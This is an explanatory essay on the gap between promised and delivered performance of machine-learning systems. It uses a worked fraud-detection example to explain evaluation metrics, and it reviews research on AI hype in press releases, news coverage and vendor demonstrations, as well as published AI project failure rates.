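# Managing expectations in applied machine learning: how overpromised performance harms clients and projects

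## What is promised in a machine-learning project

Machine learning is a way of making software in which a computer derives the rule for a task from examples, instead of a programmer writing the rule. Insurers use it to pick out suspicious claims, and hospitals use it to sort scans. Most organisations that want such a system do not build it alone. The client pays for the system and uses it. A vendor sells a product, and a consultant builds, chooses or advises on a system for a fee. Before the work starts, these parties form expectations of how well the system will perform, which shape the budget and the client's plans for its staff. The expectation gap is the difference between the performance the client expects and what the system delivers. Managing expectations means keeping the client's expectations close to what the evidence supports.

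In its guidelines for business use of AI, Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications sorts contracts into three types: use of a general-purpose AI service, use of a general-purpose service that a provider has customised for one client, and development of a new system by the client together with specialists. Delivered performance can fall short of what was promised in all three. Nobody has performance figures yet for a system that is still to be developed, and although the vendor of a ready-made service may have plenty, they were usually measured on somebody else's data.

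### How a model learns and how a test set measures it

In conventional software, engineers write a program and the computer applies it to inputs. Giray (2020) explains in *A Software Engineering Perspective on Engineering Machine Learning Systems* that in machine learning the computer instead receives inputs together with the correct outputs, and an algorithm searches a large space of candidate programs for one that scores well on a chosen measure. The result is a model, a function from inputs to outputs. For a fraud detector, the inputs are past claims (the amount, the date, the claimant's history) and the outputs are the investigators' verdicts. The algorithm learns by adjusting numbers inside the function until its outputs match the verdicts as often as possible.

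A model's agreement with the examples used to build it proves little, because a function with enough adjustable numbers can store the answers and reproduce them. Developers therefore keep some cases, called the test set, out of model building and use them only to measure performance. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, summarises the convention as "Anything goes on the training set"; the ranking of models depends on the test set alone. The convention fails when the model receives information during development that it will not have in use. This fault, known as data leakage, inflates the measured performance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a programme that guards against one form of leakage by testing volunteers' models on blind data in a closed environment.

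The vendor of a general-purpose language model has already trained it, so clients who use one may skip the training and write instructions instead. They still need a test set of their own cases with known answers.

A model's test results predict its performance on new cases only to the extent that those cases resemble the test data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) points out that the famous benchmark results of its time came largely from test data nearly identical in distribution to the training data. The data on which a client uses a model seldom match its training data so closely, a difference called distribution shift. In *Requirements Engineering for Machine Learning* (Vogelsang and Borg, 2019), a data scientist with over twenty years' experience describes a client whose employees had entered records to suit the company's incentive system, so the records did not reflect reality.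 The model looked good in development but was useless once deployed. A test set held out from such records would not reveal the problem, because its records are false in the same way.

### One thousand insurance claims

Suppose an insurer tests a fraud detector on 1,000 claims that investigators have already settled, 50 of which are fraudulent. The detector flags 60 claims, and 40 of those are fraudulent.

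| | Model flags the claim | Model passes the claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Honest | 20 | 930 | 950 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model gets right, here 40 plus 930 out of 1,000, or 97%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are actually positive, here 40 of 60, or 67%. Recall is the share of positive cases that the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The same model on the same claims therefore yields figures ranging from 67% to 97%, and a salesperson could truthfully quote any of them.

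The 97% accuracy is the least informative figure. A rule that flags nothing gets the 950 honest claims right and scores 95% without finding any fraud. Google advises developers to avoid accuracy when one class is much rarer than the other. People judge a model against a baseline, which can be either a trivial rule like this one or the current process. If the insurer's investigators now find 25 of the 50 frauds unaided, the baseline for recall is 50%, and the model's 80% is a large gain.

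Raising recall usually lowers precision. Most models score each claim, and somebody chooses the threshold above which a claim is flagged. Lowering the threshold tends to catch more frauds but also to flag more honest claimants. A system that flags all 1,000 claims has a recall of 100% and a precision of 5%. A vendor can therefore meet any promise about recall alone by flagging enough claims. Whether a client should favour precision or recall depends on how much harm a missed fraud does compared with a false accusation.

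The base rate is the share of positive cases in the population on which the client uses the model, which is 5% in the table. Precision depends heavily on it. Suppose the insurer uses the same model on another line of business, where only 10 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, and the model still catches 80% of frauds and flags about 2.1% of honest claims (20 of 950 in the table). It would then catch 8 frauds and flag about 21 honest claims, so precision would fall from 67% to about 28%. Accuracy would rise slightly, to nearly 98%, but the flag-nothing rule would score 99%. The experienced data scientist whom Vogelsang and Borg interviewed said that most people do not understand this dependence, and preferred to quote lift, which is precision divided by the base rate. The lift in the original table is about 13, which means that a flagged claim is about 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as a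 claim picked at random.

All these figures come from a sample, and another 1,000 claims would give somewhat different ones. A confidence interval is the range of true values reasonably compatible with the measured result. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, compares several ways of calculating it and finds the usual textbook formula among the least accurate, especially with few cases or high scores. One of the better choices is the Wilson interval:

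$$\frac{n\hat p+\tfrac{1}{2}z^2}{n+z^2}\;\pm\;\frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{n\hat p(1-\hat p)+\tfrac{1}{4}z^2}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the measured share, $n$ is the number of cases measured, and $z$ is 1.96 for the usual 95% interval. The formula roughly amounts to adding two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the sample, which lowers very high scores slightly.

People tend to get $n$ wrong. For recall, it is the 50 frauds, not the 1,000 claims, so the insurer's measured 80% is compatible with a true recall from 67% to 89%. Anglin gives a similar example: a measured recall of 88% means 84% to 91% if the sample held 300 positive cases, and 72% to 96% if it held 30. The interval also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten claims from one fraud ring carry less information than ten unrelated claims, so related claims make the correct interval wider. Even a correct interval covers only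 sampling error, and distribution shift and false records add further uncertainty.

Published scores can also be ambiguous about which questions they cover. NIST's *New Report*, a notice from February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Accuracy across the wider population has the larger uncertainty, and two models can differ clearly on the benchmark without differing clearly across that population. Clients nearly always care about accuracy across a wider population, made up of the questions that arise in their own work.

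### Why nobody knows the figure beforehand

An engineer who writes a program to add sales tax to an invoice can state the right output for every input and correct the code until it produces that output. The program may be late or slow, but nobody doubts that it can compute the tax. An engineer starting work on a program that detects fraudulent claims can't be as certain it will work, because investigators cannot write down the full rule they follow, and nobody has yet examined whether the claim records hold enough information to separate fraudulent claims from honest ones.

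Storia Law's *8 Points about AI Development Agreements*, by a Japanese lawyer who sat on the committee for the government's contract guidance on AI, stresses that "neither the vendor nor the user knows" whether development will go well. The lawyer attributes this uncertainty to the inductive method of machine learning, which generalizes from a limited set of examples to cases outside it, whereas conventional development works deductively from specification to code. Performance on unseen cases is therefore difficult to guarantee in principle.

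How accurate a model can be depends partly on the data. If two claims are identical in every recorded field and only one is fraudulent, no model can get both right. The lowest error that any model could reach on a task is called the Bayes error rate, and *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* (2021) names two sources for it, incomplete data that lack the fields needed to tell cases apart and wrong labels. Better records might lower this rate, but a larger computing budget does not. The rate is hard to estimate from a finite sample, so a client cannot look it up before paying for development.

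Developers also can't be sure how far above the floor a given model will perform. *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (2021) notes that training the same model several times on the same data produces different defects. One company in the study retrained on all its data each time it collected more, and performance sometimes dropped unpredictably.

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested how accurately people and models can forecast performance without running a trial. They collected 2,290 published test results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote a description of each test with the scores removed, and asked forecasters to predict the score on a scale of 0 to 100. The best forecaster, the later model GPT-5, missed by about 15 points on average. Seven doctoral students in the field, working on a smaller set, missed by about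 20 points, hardly better than the 22-point error from always guessing the average. Seven students are a small sample, and stronger models may forecast better by now. Still, a performance figure deserves little confidence when a specialist has only heard the project described.

Results from related tasks help a great deal. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) predicted how language models would score in a language left out of the analysis, using their scores in other languages. The average difficulty of the new language came out within about 3 points and the score of a particular model within about 6. A few misses were huge: one model, Apertus-70B, scored 23% in English where the method implied 75%. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a method published in *Nature* in 2026, goes further. It rates tasks on 18 abilities, runs a model on many rated tasks to find where it starts to fail, and then predicts success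 or failure on unfamiliar tasks with about 88% accuracy. (That figure needs a baseline like any other accuracy. If a model succeeds on 80% of tasks, always predicting success scores 80%.)

People can estimate accuracy in advance, and their estimates improve with every relevant test already run. The "impossibility of prior estimation", a phrase Vogelsang and Borg quote from a survey of engineers, is therefore too strong as a general statement. But such estimates have succeeded for well-defined test questions and models with a long record of results. A new fraud detector for one insurer's records has no such history, so a forecast of its accuracy should give a wider range.

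### Optimism, overpromising and fraud

A vendor has to make some forecast, so a wrong one is not in itself a fault. A vendor with the test results above might tell the insurer that it expects to catch about four frauds in five, but that the test held only 50 frauds, so the true figure could be as low as 67%, and that the insurer's newer claims may differ. If the system then catches 68%, the vendor was optimistic but still honest, because it had disclosed that the figure could be that low.

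Overpromising is stating or implying a level of performance that the available evidence does not support. A vendor overpromises by quoting a figure without its range and caveat, or by advertising "97% accurate" to a client who will take this to mean that the system catches 97% of frauds, even though the number is correct. A consultant who sincerely believes an unsupported figure still overpromises by stating it. Vendors can also overpromise by leaving a client's expectations uncorrected. Some clients demand a system with no false positives at all, according to *A Meta-Summary of Challenges in Building Products with ML Components* (2023), and a vendor who does not challenge that demand implies that it can be met.

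Fraud, in the everyday sense, means knowingly making a false claim to win the client's money, for instance by inventing a test or concealing a second one in which recall was 50%. The law adds conditions that differ between countries. The distinction between optimism and overpromising is more useful to a buyer, because it depends on evidence the buyer can ask to see, while fraud depends on what the speaker knew. Hype is a wider term for public claims, by anyone, that exaggerate what a technology does or soon will do. It can raise clients' expectations before any vendor has spoken to them.

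### How an inflated promise could do harm

If the vendor promises the insurer a recall of 95% and the system delivers the 80% shown in the table, the harm may begin before anyone builds anything, when the client chooses the problem. A client who overrates the technology may give it a task where errors have serious consequences and pass over a more modest one that it would do well. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) offers some support for this. The study collected data on how people who see a model answer one question revise their beliefs about how it will do on others. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models could perform worse on the tasks people chose to give them, because people misjudged where the models would succeed. The study treats people in the aggregate, and their guesses may change as they gain experience.

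Expectations also affect the budget. An insurer that expects 95% from its records as they stand has no reason to pay investigators to correct old verdicts or fill in missing fields, even though that work might have raised the figure it could reach. *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps* describes users with high expectations and very noisy data who start expensive training that is almost certain to fail.

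The largest losses probably come when the client reorganizes its business based on the promised number. At 95% recall, the model misses 2 or 3 frauds in every 1,000 claims, and the insurer may decide that it doesn't need the team that rechecks unflagged claims. If recall turns out to be 80%, the model misses 10, four times as many as planned, and the insurer no longer has the team that might have caught them.

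Then the client cancels. The system fell short of the promise, but it found 15 more frauds than the old process, which found 25 in 50. A client that compares the result only with the promise may give up that gain and refuse the next proposal, even if it is sound. Practitioners at smaller firms interviewed for *Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* expected that if they disappointed users, they would lose the users' trust and eventually the users themselves.

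Expectations that are too low can do the same kind of damage. An insurer that assumes machine learning cannot detect fraud, perhaps because a trial with a weaker model failed two years earlier, also misses the 15 extra frauds. Its accounts don't show this loss, because there is no failed project to record.

This sequence is a hypothesis. Each step is plausible, but any of them may fail to occur. An experienced buyer may hear 95% and plan for 75%, or may keep the old team in place until the system has run for a year. A bold promise may even win funding for a useful project when a sober forecast would not. The main difficulty is that poor data can produce both a wide expectation gap and a failed project, so the two can occur together even if the promise did no harm. A proper test would compare projects with similar data and problems whose clients had heard different promises.

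## How press coverage and vendor claims raise expectations

Few clients read the test report behind a performance figure. They hear the figure from a salesperson, a colleague or a newspaper, and each person who repeats it tends to leave out detail. Suppose a university group built the fraud detector from the table of 1,000 claims, after two investigators spent three months correcting the insurer's old verdicts. A second insurer then hears about the result and wants a system of its own.

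| Step | What people hear | What has dropped out | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Recall of 80%, precision of 67%, on one insurer's settled claims | From the abstract, the range of 67% to 89% for recall | Researchers, who compete for reviewers' attention |
| Press release | The system detects four in five frauds | The single insurer, the corrected records, the honest claimants it flags | The university, which wants coverage |
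| Headline | AI spots insurance cheats with 97% accuracy | What accuracy means, and that flagging nothing scores 95% | The newspaper, which wants readers |
| Sales demonstration | Six frauds caught in a row, within seconds | The misses, the preparation by staff, the running cost | The vendor, who wants a sale |
| Client's brief | The system must catch at least 97% of frauds | That the number came from other data and measured something else | The manager who needs a budget approved |

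By the last row, the 97% is described as recall instead of accuracy, though the researchers had measured recall at 80%. Nobody in the example lied, but each person left out something that would have been long or awkward to explain. The second insurer could go back to the paper, whereas a client whose vendor starts from an in-house test may have no full version to consult.

### Papers and press releases

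Exaggeration can begin in the research paper. Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025), in *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, counted promotional words such as "novel", "robust" and "outstanding" in the abstracts of 17 million articles from 2000 to 2024. The words became more frequent in all 23 fields and rose markedly from 2023, probably because of AI writing tools. Computer science now uses them more than any other field. The count is crude because it includes words such as "robust" and "efficient", which can describe measured properties in computer science. Jargon is harder to blame for the rise over time, but an abstract full of praise may still report its numbers correctly.

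Researchers can also raise expectations without citing any numbers, by giving an everyday word a narrow technical definition. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) gives the example of "reasoning", which a well-known paper on language models uses for the text a model produces before its final answer. That paper leaves open whether the model is really reasoning, but its title states that the technique "elicits reasoning". A vendor who advertises reasoning to an insurer benefits from the everyday meaning, and can fall back on the narrow one when the system misjudges a claim. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", whether or not anyone intends to deceive. Their argument is philosophical and based on examples, so we can only guess how much such words mislead actual buyers.

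The best evidence on press releases comes from health research. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, compared 462 releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the scientific papers behind them and the 668 news stories that followed. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went beyond the paper by giving readers more direct advice, presenting a correlation as a cause, or applying an animal result to humans. Between 33% and 40% of the releases were exaggerated, depending on the type of exaggeration.

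Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019) repeated the study with press releases from 2014 and 2015. The table shows the share of news stories that exaggerated when the press release did and when it did not.

| Type of exaggeration | 2011, release exaggerated | 2011, release accurate | 2014–15, release exaggerated | 2014–15, release accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 58% | 17% | 49% | 60% |
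| Cause from correlation | 81% | 18% | 82% | 16% |
| Humans from animals | 86% | 10% | 72% | 9% |

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news coverage held up for causal claims and for animal research, but not for advice. Bratton and colleagues suspect that their definition of exaggerated advice is the reason. Under that definition, if a study linked chocolate to better health and a press officer sensibly added that nobody should overindulge, the coders had to count the addition as an exaggeration.

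Exaggerating may win press officers less coverage than they expect. In the 2011 sample, 57% of the releases with inflated causal claims got into the news, compared with 50% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the later sample, the figures were 57% and 56%. But a Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found that exaggerated releases were about 1.5 times as likely to get coverage, so it is unclear whether exaggeration helps.

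These comparisons are observational, and a reporter who interviews an enthusiastic scientist might overstate the result whatever the release said. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested for cause and effect in *Claims of causality in health news*, a randomised trial of 312 releases from nine press offices. They matched the causal claims in some releases to the evidence and added explicit caveats to others. Bratton and colleagues describe the pattern in that trial as similar.

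The percentages are for health news and don't measure how often AI announcements are exaggerated. But they suggest that a client who sees an implausible figure in a newspaper should check the vendor's announcement for it before blaming the reporter.

### AI in the news

Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan catalogued flaws in news stories about AI in *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (2022). They drew on more than 50 articles from the *New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat. Some of the pitfalls concern pictures of robots or talk of machines that think. About half directly affect how well readers expect a system to work.

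Press coverage can raise expectations by reporting performance numbers without context. A Bloomberg story reported that an algorithm from the University of Chicago forecast crime with "90% accuracy" but gave no details that would help readers interpret the figure. Without the base rate, readers cannot tell whether the algorithm beats a rule that never predicts crime. Comparisons with human skill can also mislead. CNN reported that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists, but the software performs only a small part of what a doctor does to reach a diagnosis. An expert's warning that the general standard of evaluation was "shoddy" appeared only near the end of the article.

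Some reporters treat a company's staff as neutral experts or copy terms from its publicity. The Pulitzer Center's *How To Report Better on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) quotes Abeba Birhane, an AI researcher at the Mozilla Foundation, as saying that reporters "tend to just pick whatever the author or the model producer has said".

Kapoor and Narayanan's fullest example is a December 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. They annotated 19 problems in it for *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, the essay that introduced the checklist. The reporter relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and used phrases from the company's website, such as "auto-grade". The article said the grader "teaches itself how to score", but the software compared pupils' answers with correct answers that people had entered. The article also played down the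 work teachers had to do to develop and digitise the assignments. As evidence that machine learning raises pupils' results, the reporter cited a study that never mentions machine learning.

The article's omission of human labour matters most to a buyer. A head teacher who relied on it would have budgeted for the software but not for the staff hours needed to make it useful. Bakpax shut down in May 2022. That fits the critics' view that educational technology is overhyped, but companies close for many reasons, so the closure does not show that the grader marked badly.

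The checklist explains how an article can mislead but doesn't give frequencies. Kapoor and Narayanan began collecting examples because they had already noticed misleading articles, so the examples may not be typical. Researchers have to classify larger samples of articles to find out how common such stories are.

*An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, 2018), an early study from the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism in Oxford, examined eight months of AI reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles dealt with industry products, initiatives or announcements, and journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best solution to a problem. Industry supplied 33% of the distinct sources, almost twice as many as academia, according to a later essay from the institute, *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The institute's own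 announcement of the study, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, changed this finding, giving 33% as the share of articles that relied on industry sources.

Newer studies suggest that press coverage of AI mixes optimism with criticism. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) coded 208 articles that the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* published between July 2021 and June 2022, shortly before ChatGPT's release. More articles stressed benefits (46%) than costs (37%). But reporters rarely used grandiose language, and more often wrote that AI had fallen short of earlier promises. More than half of the articles mentioned technical shortcomings.

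When reporters cited only people with a stake in the product, 71% of the articles mainly stressed benefits, compared with 46% when they also cited other people and 12% when they cited nobody with a stake. Part of this gap probably comes from the subject, since reporters call the vendor about a product launch but call other people about a scandal. University researchers counted as having a stake if they were developing the system, so a professor's endorsement may not be as independent as clients think.

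Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, used language models to extract the morals of 8,924 AI stories from North America, China, India and the Middle East, published between January 2022 and September 2024. Cautionary morals were 15 percentage points more common in North American stories than in the rest. Most of this gap reflects a more negative North American press in general, since it shrank to 5 points after controlling for how negative each article was. But North American readers got a less negative picture of AI than of other subjects, with about 33% of AI stories negative compared with 41% of other stories.

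Press coverage can also warn about AI without questioning how well it performs. A columnist who warns that AI will replace claims investigators assumes that it can do their job. João Magalhães and Rik Smit found a similar pattern in leading newspapers from the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between 2020 and 2023. According to *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their work, coverage was often critical but presented AI's impact as unavoidable, with comparisons to nuclear weapons. A manager who read such an article could fear AI and still expect far too much of it.

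Trade publications are probably closer to what clients read at work, and their tone is more positive. Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, coded 498 Danish articles from 2025 about AI in companies, judging tone by the headline and subheading. Overall, 47% were positive and 21% negative. In trade media, 54% were positive and 11% negative, while national news media were nearly balanced, with 38% positive and 34% negative. A third of the articles concerned strategy and positioning, typically a company's plans and what it hoped to gain. Only about 12% dealt with economy and operations, and under 6% with companies that used AI little or not at all.

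That selection can mislead readers even if every article is accurate. Vestergaard and colleagues compare it with a survey by the business organisation Dansk Erhverv, in which 73% of the members using AI reported greater efficiency but only 27% reported a direct improvement in revenue or earnings. A manager who reads mostly about plans does not learn about this difference.

Tone is an imperfect guide to overpromising. A researcher coding text for superlatives or enthusiasm would miss "97% accurate", even if the figure were misleading. None of these studies compared performance figures with the tests that produced them, the way Sumner and colleagues compared health claims with the research papers behind them.

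### What a chosen demonstration proves

Clients often first see a system at work in the vendor's demonstration, which is more persuasive than a table of results. A demonstration can mislead even when everything on the screen is real.

Suppose the salesperson shows the insurer six known frauds and the detector flags all six. If somebody had drawn the six at random from a large pool, this would be informative. A detector with 80% recall would catch all six about 26% of the time, and one with 50% recall, no better than the insurer's present investigators, under 2% of the time. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strongly the result favours the better detector:

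$$\frac{0.8^6}{0.5^6}\approx 17$$

A client who had thought the two detectors equally likely should now give odds of 17 to 1 on the better one. But suppose the salesperson tried all 50 known frauds the day before and picked six that the detector caught. The better detector catches 40 and the worse one 25, so the salesperson can find six with either. The probability of a clean demonstration is then 1 for both detectors, so the ratio is 1 and the client has learned nothing about which one is on the screen.

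Systems that generate text or images allow another form of selection, because the same request can give a different result each time. If a model writes an acceptable report in 30% of attempts, a presenter who makes five independent attempts before a demonstration has an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of getting at least one acceptable report. The presenter can then show the client that report and leave out the other attempts.

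Staff may also have cleaned up the input or adjusted the system until the chosen cases worked, so those cases no longer test the system. A demonstration on clean data leaves out the cost of cleaning it, and ten minutes of use is little basis for estimating the cost of processing a year of claims.

People judge from a few cases how a system will do on others, as the study of human expectations discussed earlier found. A demonstration of chosen successes can therefore mislead a client, even if the presenter chose them only to avoid wasting the audience's time. It does show that the system can do the task at least once, and it lets the client's staff judge whether they could work with the screens. But a vendor who knows that the detector misses half of all frauds and shows six successes without comment is overpromising.

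### Industry analysts and the hype cycle

Many large companies also buy advice from industry analysts, firms that assess technologies and sell forecasts about them. Pollock and Williams, who study how expectations affect technology markets, describe the growth of these independent intermediaries between vendors and clients. The analysts make money from expectations about technologies they don't have to build.

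The well-known hype cycle, a curve drawn by the research firm Gartner, shows expectations of a new technology climbing to a peak, dropping into a "trough of disillusionment" and settling on a "plateau of productivity". Gartner recommends the charts to clients as a way to tell hype from what is commercially viable. In *Scrutinizing Gartner's hype cycle approach*, Steinert and Leifer (2010) examine the model's theory and a series of its annual reports, and describe a strong influence on the technology strategy and investment decisions of large companies.

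The curve has not been a good description of how technologies develop. Vicsek and colleagues review research in which expectations went through several rounds of hype and disappointment, or in which optimistic and pessimistic accounts circulated at the same time. Media attention and inflated language did not always rise together either. Some scholars call the model a folk theory. AI fits it poorly. The number of AI articles in the three American newspapers began to rise around 2016, peaked in 2019, declined, and then rose sharply in 2023 after the launch of ChatGPT. Anyone who had taken 2019 for the peak would have expected a trough followed by a gentle recovery. AI had also been through several earlier periods of disappointment, known as "AI winters", while the curve includes only one.

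The curve is popular because it contains some truth. People do get carried away and then disappointed. The sociologist Nik Brown writes that people who work around biotechnology seem to swing between the two, though Brown adds that this may itself be exaggerated. A more basic defect for clients is that the curve describes what people in general expect of a technology, while an insurer needs to know what share of the fraudulent claims it receives a particular system will catch. A technology may suit one insurer's records well even when general expectations of it are at their lowest.

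### From coverage to the client's brief

Little is known about how much press coverage and vendor claims change what clients ask for. The studies of AI news coded the content of articles, but none traced an article to a reader who later commissioned a system, or compared the briefs of clients who had read different things. Vicsek and colleagues caution that readers rarely just adopt the slant of what they read, and that education and experience with a topic affect how they respond. In an earlier Danish study that Vestergaard and colleagues mention, several small and medium-sized companies asked for less coverage of threats and revolutions and more of how firms use AI.

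Other sources of expectations may matter more than press coverage and vendor claims. A manager may have seen a competitor's announcement, or may use a chatbot every day and assume that a fraud detector will work as well. Expectations can also shape coverage, when editors of trade magazines print what their readers already believe.

A cheap experiment could test the last steps of the chain. Researchers could give purchasing managers the same article with or without the test conditions, then ask each manager to write a performance requirement. Until somebody does this, the claim that press coverage inflates clients' demands rests on plausibility and consultants' anecdotes.

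### The case for hype

Sociologists have a more favourable account of inflated promises. The sociology of expectations, the subject of an editorial by Borup, Brown and colleagues (*The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, 2006), studies the effects promises have in the present, whether or not they later come true. Harro van Lente and colleagues call expectations "performative", meaning that they help to bring about what they describe. They do so because they attract "the interest of necessary allies", according to a passage quoted in Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017). Brown and Michael, in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), consider promises especially important before a product reaches the market, when nobody can yet demonstrate its value but it still needs funding.

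According to LaCroix and colleagues, John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955 to attract attention and secure funding for a summer workshop at Dartmouth. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* (Lewis, Zamith and Bunquin, 2025) describes the same process in news organisations, where hype helps bring partners together and justify investment.

The argument for allowing some exaggeration seems to suit machine learning well, because models often improve with more data. Suppose a vendor's fraud detector catches 80% of fraudulent claims and would catch 90% if it could learn from the records of five insurers. No insurer wants to share its records for a detector that catches only 80%, so the vendor advertises 90%. Five insurers sign up, and with their combined records the detector reaches 90%. If the vendor had given the honest figure, everyone might have been left with the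 weaker detector. If this happens often, a rule against all exaggeration would deprive society of some useful technology.

The vendor, however, is mostly risking other people's money. Until the detector improves, the five insurers pay fraudulent claims they expected it to catch, and honest customers have to defend claims it wrongly flags. The vendor keeps its fees even if the detector never improves. The Pulitzer Center's guide describes a case from American health care in which the risk fell on patients. In 2016 the software company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals used it without any independent test. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 and found that it performed much worse than advertised. Epic stopped selling that version a year later.

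The argument that bold promises attract the resources needed to fulfil them looks stronger than it is, because people remember the promises that came true and forget the projects that lost their funding to a bolder rival. A promise can also only help to create what is possible. Money and allies can supply more data, better labels and larger models, but not details of old insurance claims that the insurer never recorded. The promise that "machine learning will transform insurance" may attract enough investment to come true, but a promise to one insurer of 95% recall by March depends on that insurer's records.

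The defence also holds only if the false figure was needed. The vendor could have told the five insurers that recall was 80% and would probably reach 90% if they pooled their claims. That promise could also have attracted insurers, though fewer might have joined, perhaps too few. Anyone defending the exaggeration has to show that the honest offer would have failed, and that the gain outweighed the losses of everyone who paid for 90% and got 80%.

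## How often AI projects fail, and how far unmet expectations explain it

Published failure rates for AI projects range from about 40% to 95%, mostly because people counted different things. A consultant who wants to lower a client's expectations can choose from these rates, but a client who takes the highest rate at face value may turn down a system that would have paid for itself.

### What the published rates measure

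People who say that more than 80% of AI projects fail often cite *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024) by RAND, an American policy institute. According to S&P Global's market research report *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects rose from 17% to 42% in a year. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey of companies by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) for the consulting firm McKinsey, 37% reported a gain in operating profit from AI. In *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering*, a survey by Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues (2024), people who build these systems reported that 45% of their projects had gone into regular use. The highest failure figure, 95%, comes from MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025).

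| Source | People asked | What counted | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 65 data scientists and engineers, about causes only | Failure, as earlier estimates defined it | Projects | Over 80% |
| S&P Global | 1,006 IT and business staff, late 2024 | Abandoning most trial projects before production | Companies with AI in use or on trial | 42% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 1,719 people, May to June 2026 | Any positive effect on operating profit | Organisations | 37% |
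| Kalinowski and colleagues | 169 practitioners, early 2022 | Reaching production | Projects they had worked on | 45% |
| MIT NANDA | People at 52 organisations | A custom tool with a marked, lasting effect | Organisations | 5% |

The 80% failure rate quoted for AI projects comes from estimates that RAND cited, and RAND didn't count failed projects itself. The quoted sentence, which appears in the trade article *AI Apocalypse*, begins "By some estimates" and says the rate is twice that of IT projects without AI. RAND's researchers interviewed 65 experienced data scientists and engineers about why projects fail, and such interviews can't show how common failure is. ITPro attributed the figure to "research cited by RAND", but TechSpot presented it as a finding of the new report.

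The figure of 2,400 projects, which another version of the claim attributes to a RAND study, probably comes from a firm called Pertama Partners. Sneider (2026), in an online summary of AI failure patterns, credits the firm with data on more than 2,400 initiatives, and a later writer may have attributed that sample to the better-known RAND. This origin is unconfirmed because Sneider's summary is second-hand and dates S&P's survey to March 2025, months after S&P had finished it.

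In its own survey, S&P asked people what percentage of AI proofs of concept, which are small trials of whether an idea works, their organisation abandons before production. The 42% is the share of companies that abandon most of them. In the *Fortune* article *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors*, Kahn (2025) described the 42% as a share of generative AI pilots, which changes the unit from companies to pilots and the technology from AI to generative AI. The average company scrapped 46% of its trials, and that average gives a company with two trials the same weight as one with 200.

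The jump from 17% to 42% in the share of companies abandoning most of their AI trials is too large to be sampling error, but it may exaggerate the change in how projects turn out. If every company abandoned 48% of its trials one year and 52% the next, the share abandoning most of them would go from zero to 100%, although hardly anything had changed. Real companies differ more from one another, so the effect is smaller. The later survey also included many newcomers, because the share of organisations using generative AI had risen from 41% to 60%.

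A company can abandon some AI trials and still have useful systems. In S&P's later survey, 76% of organisations said generative AI had helped revenue growth and 74% said it had helped control costs, although both shares had fallen by five points. *Agentic AI Use Cases* (Hanselman and Johnston, 2026) discusses the next round of the survey, which found many projects stuck in limited deployment but most of them, in the respondents' view, delivering value.

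Gartner publishes both surveys and forecasts, and only the surveys are evidence of how often AI projects have failed. Kalinowski and colleagues cite a Gartner figure from around 2021 that 53% of projects reach production. In July 2024, according to a reference list on Spanforge's website, Gartner predicted that companies would abandon 30% of generative AI projects after proof of concept by the end of 2025. In June 2025, as PPC Land reports, it predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects, which use systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, by the end of 2027.

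McKinsey's 37% figure rests on a demanding measure of success. The survey drew responses from 97 countries, and 36% of respondents worked for organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. A fraud detector that saves $400,000 a year at an insurer with an operating profit of $500 million raises profit by 0.08%, which a manager filling in a survey may not notice. Tinkoff told ITPro that 80% of respondents credited AI with improving their own productivity. Either these gains are too small or too scattered to show up in the accounts, or people overrate them. The survey results don't show which, but it would be wrong to say that the other 63% of companies failed.

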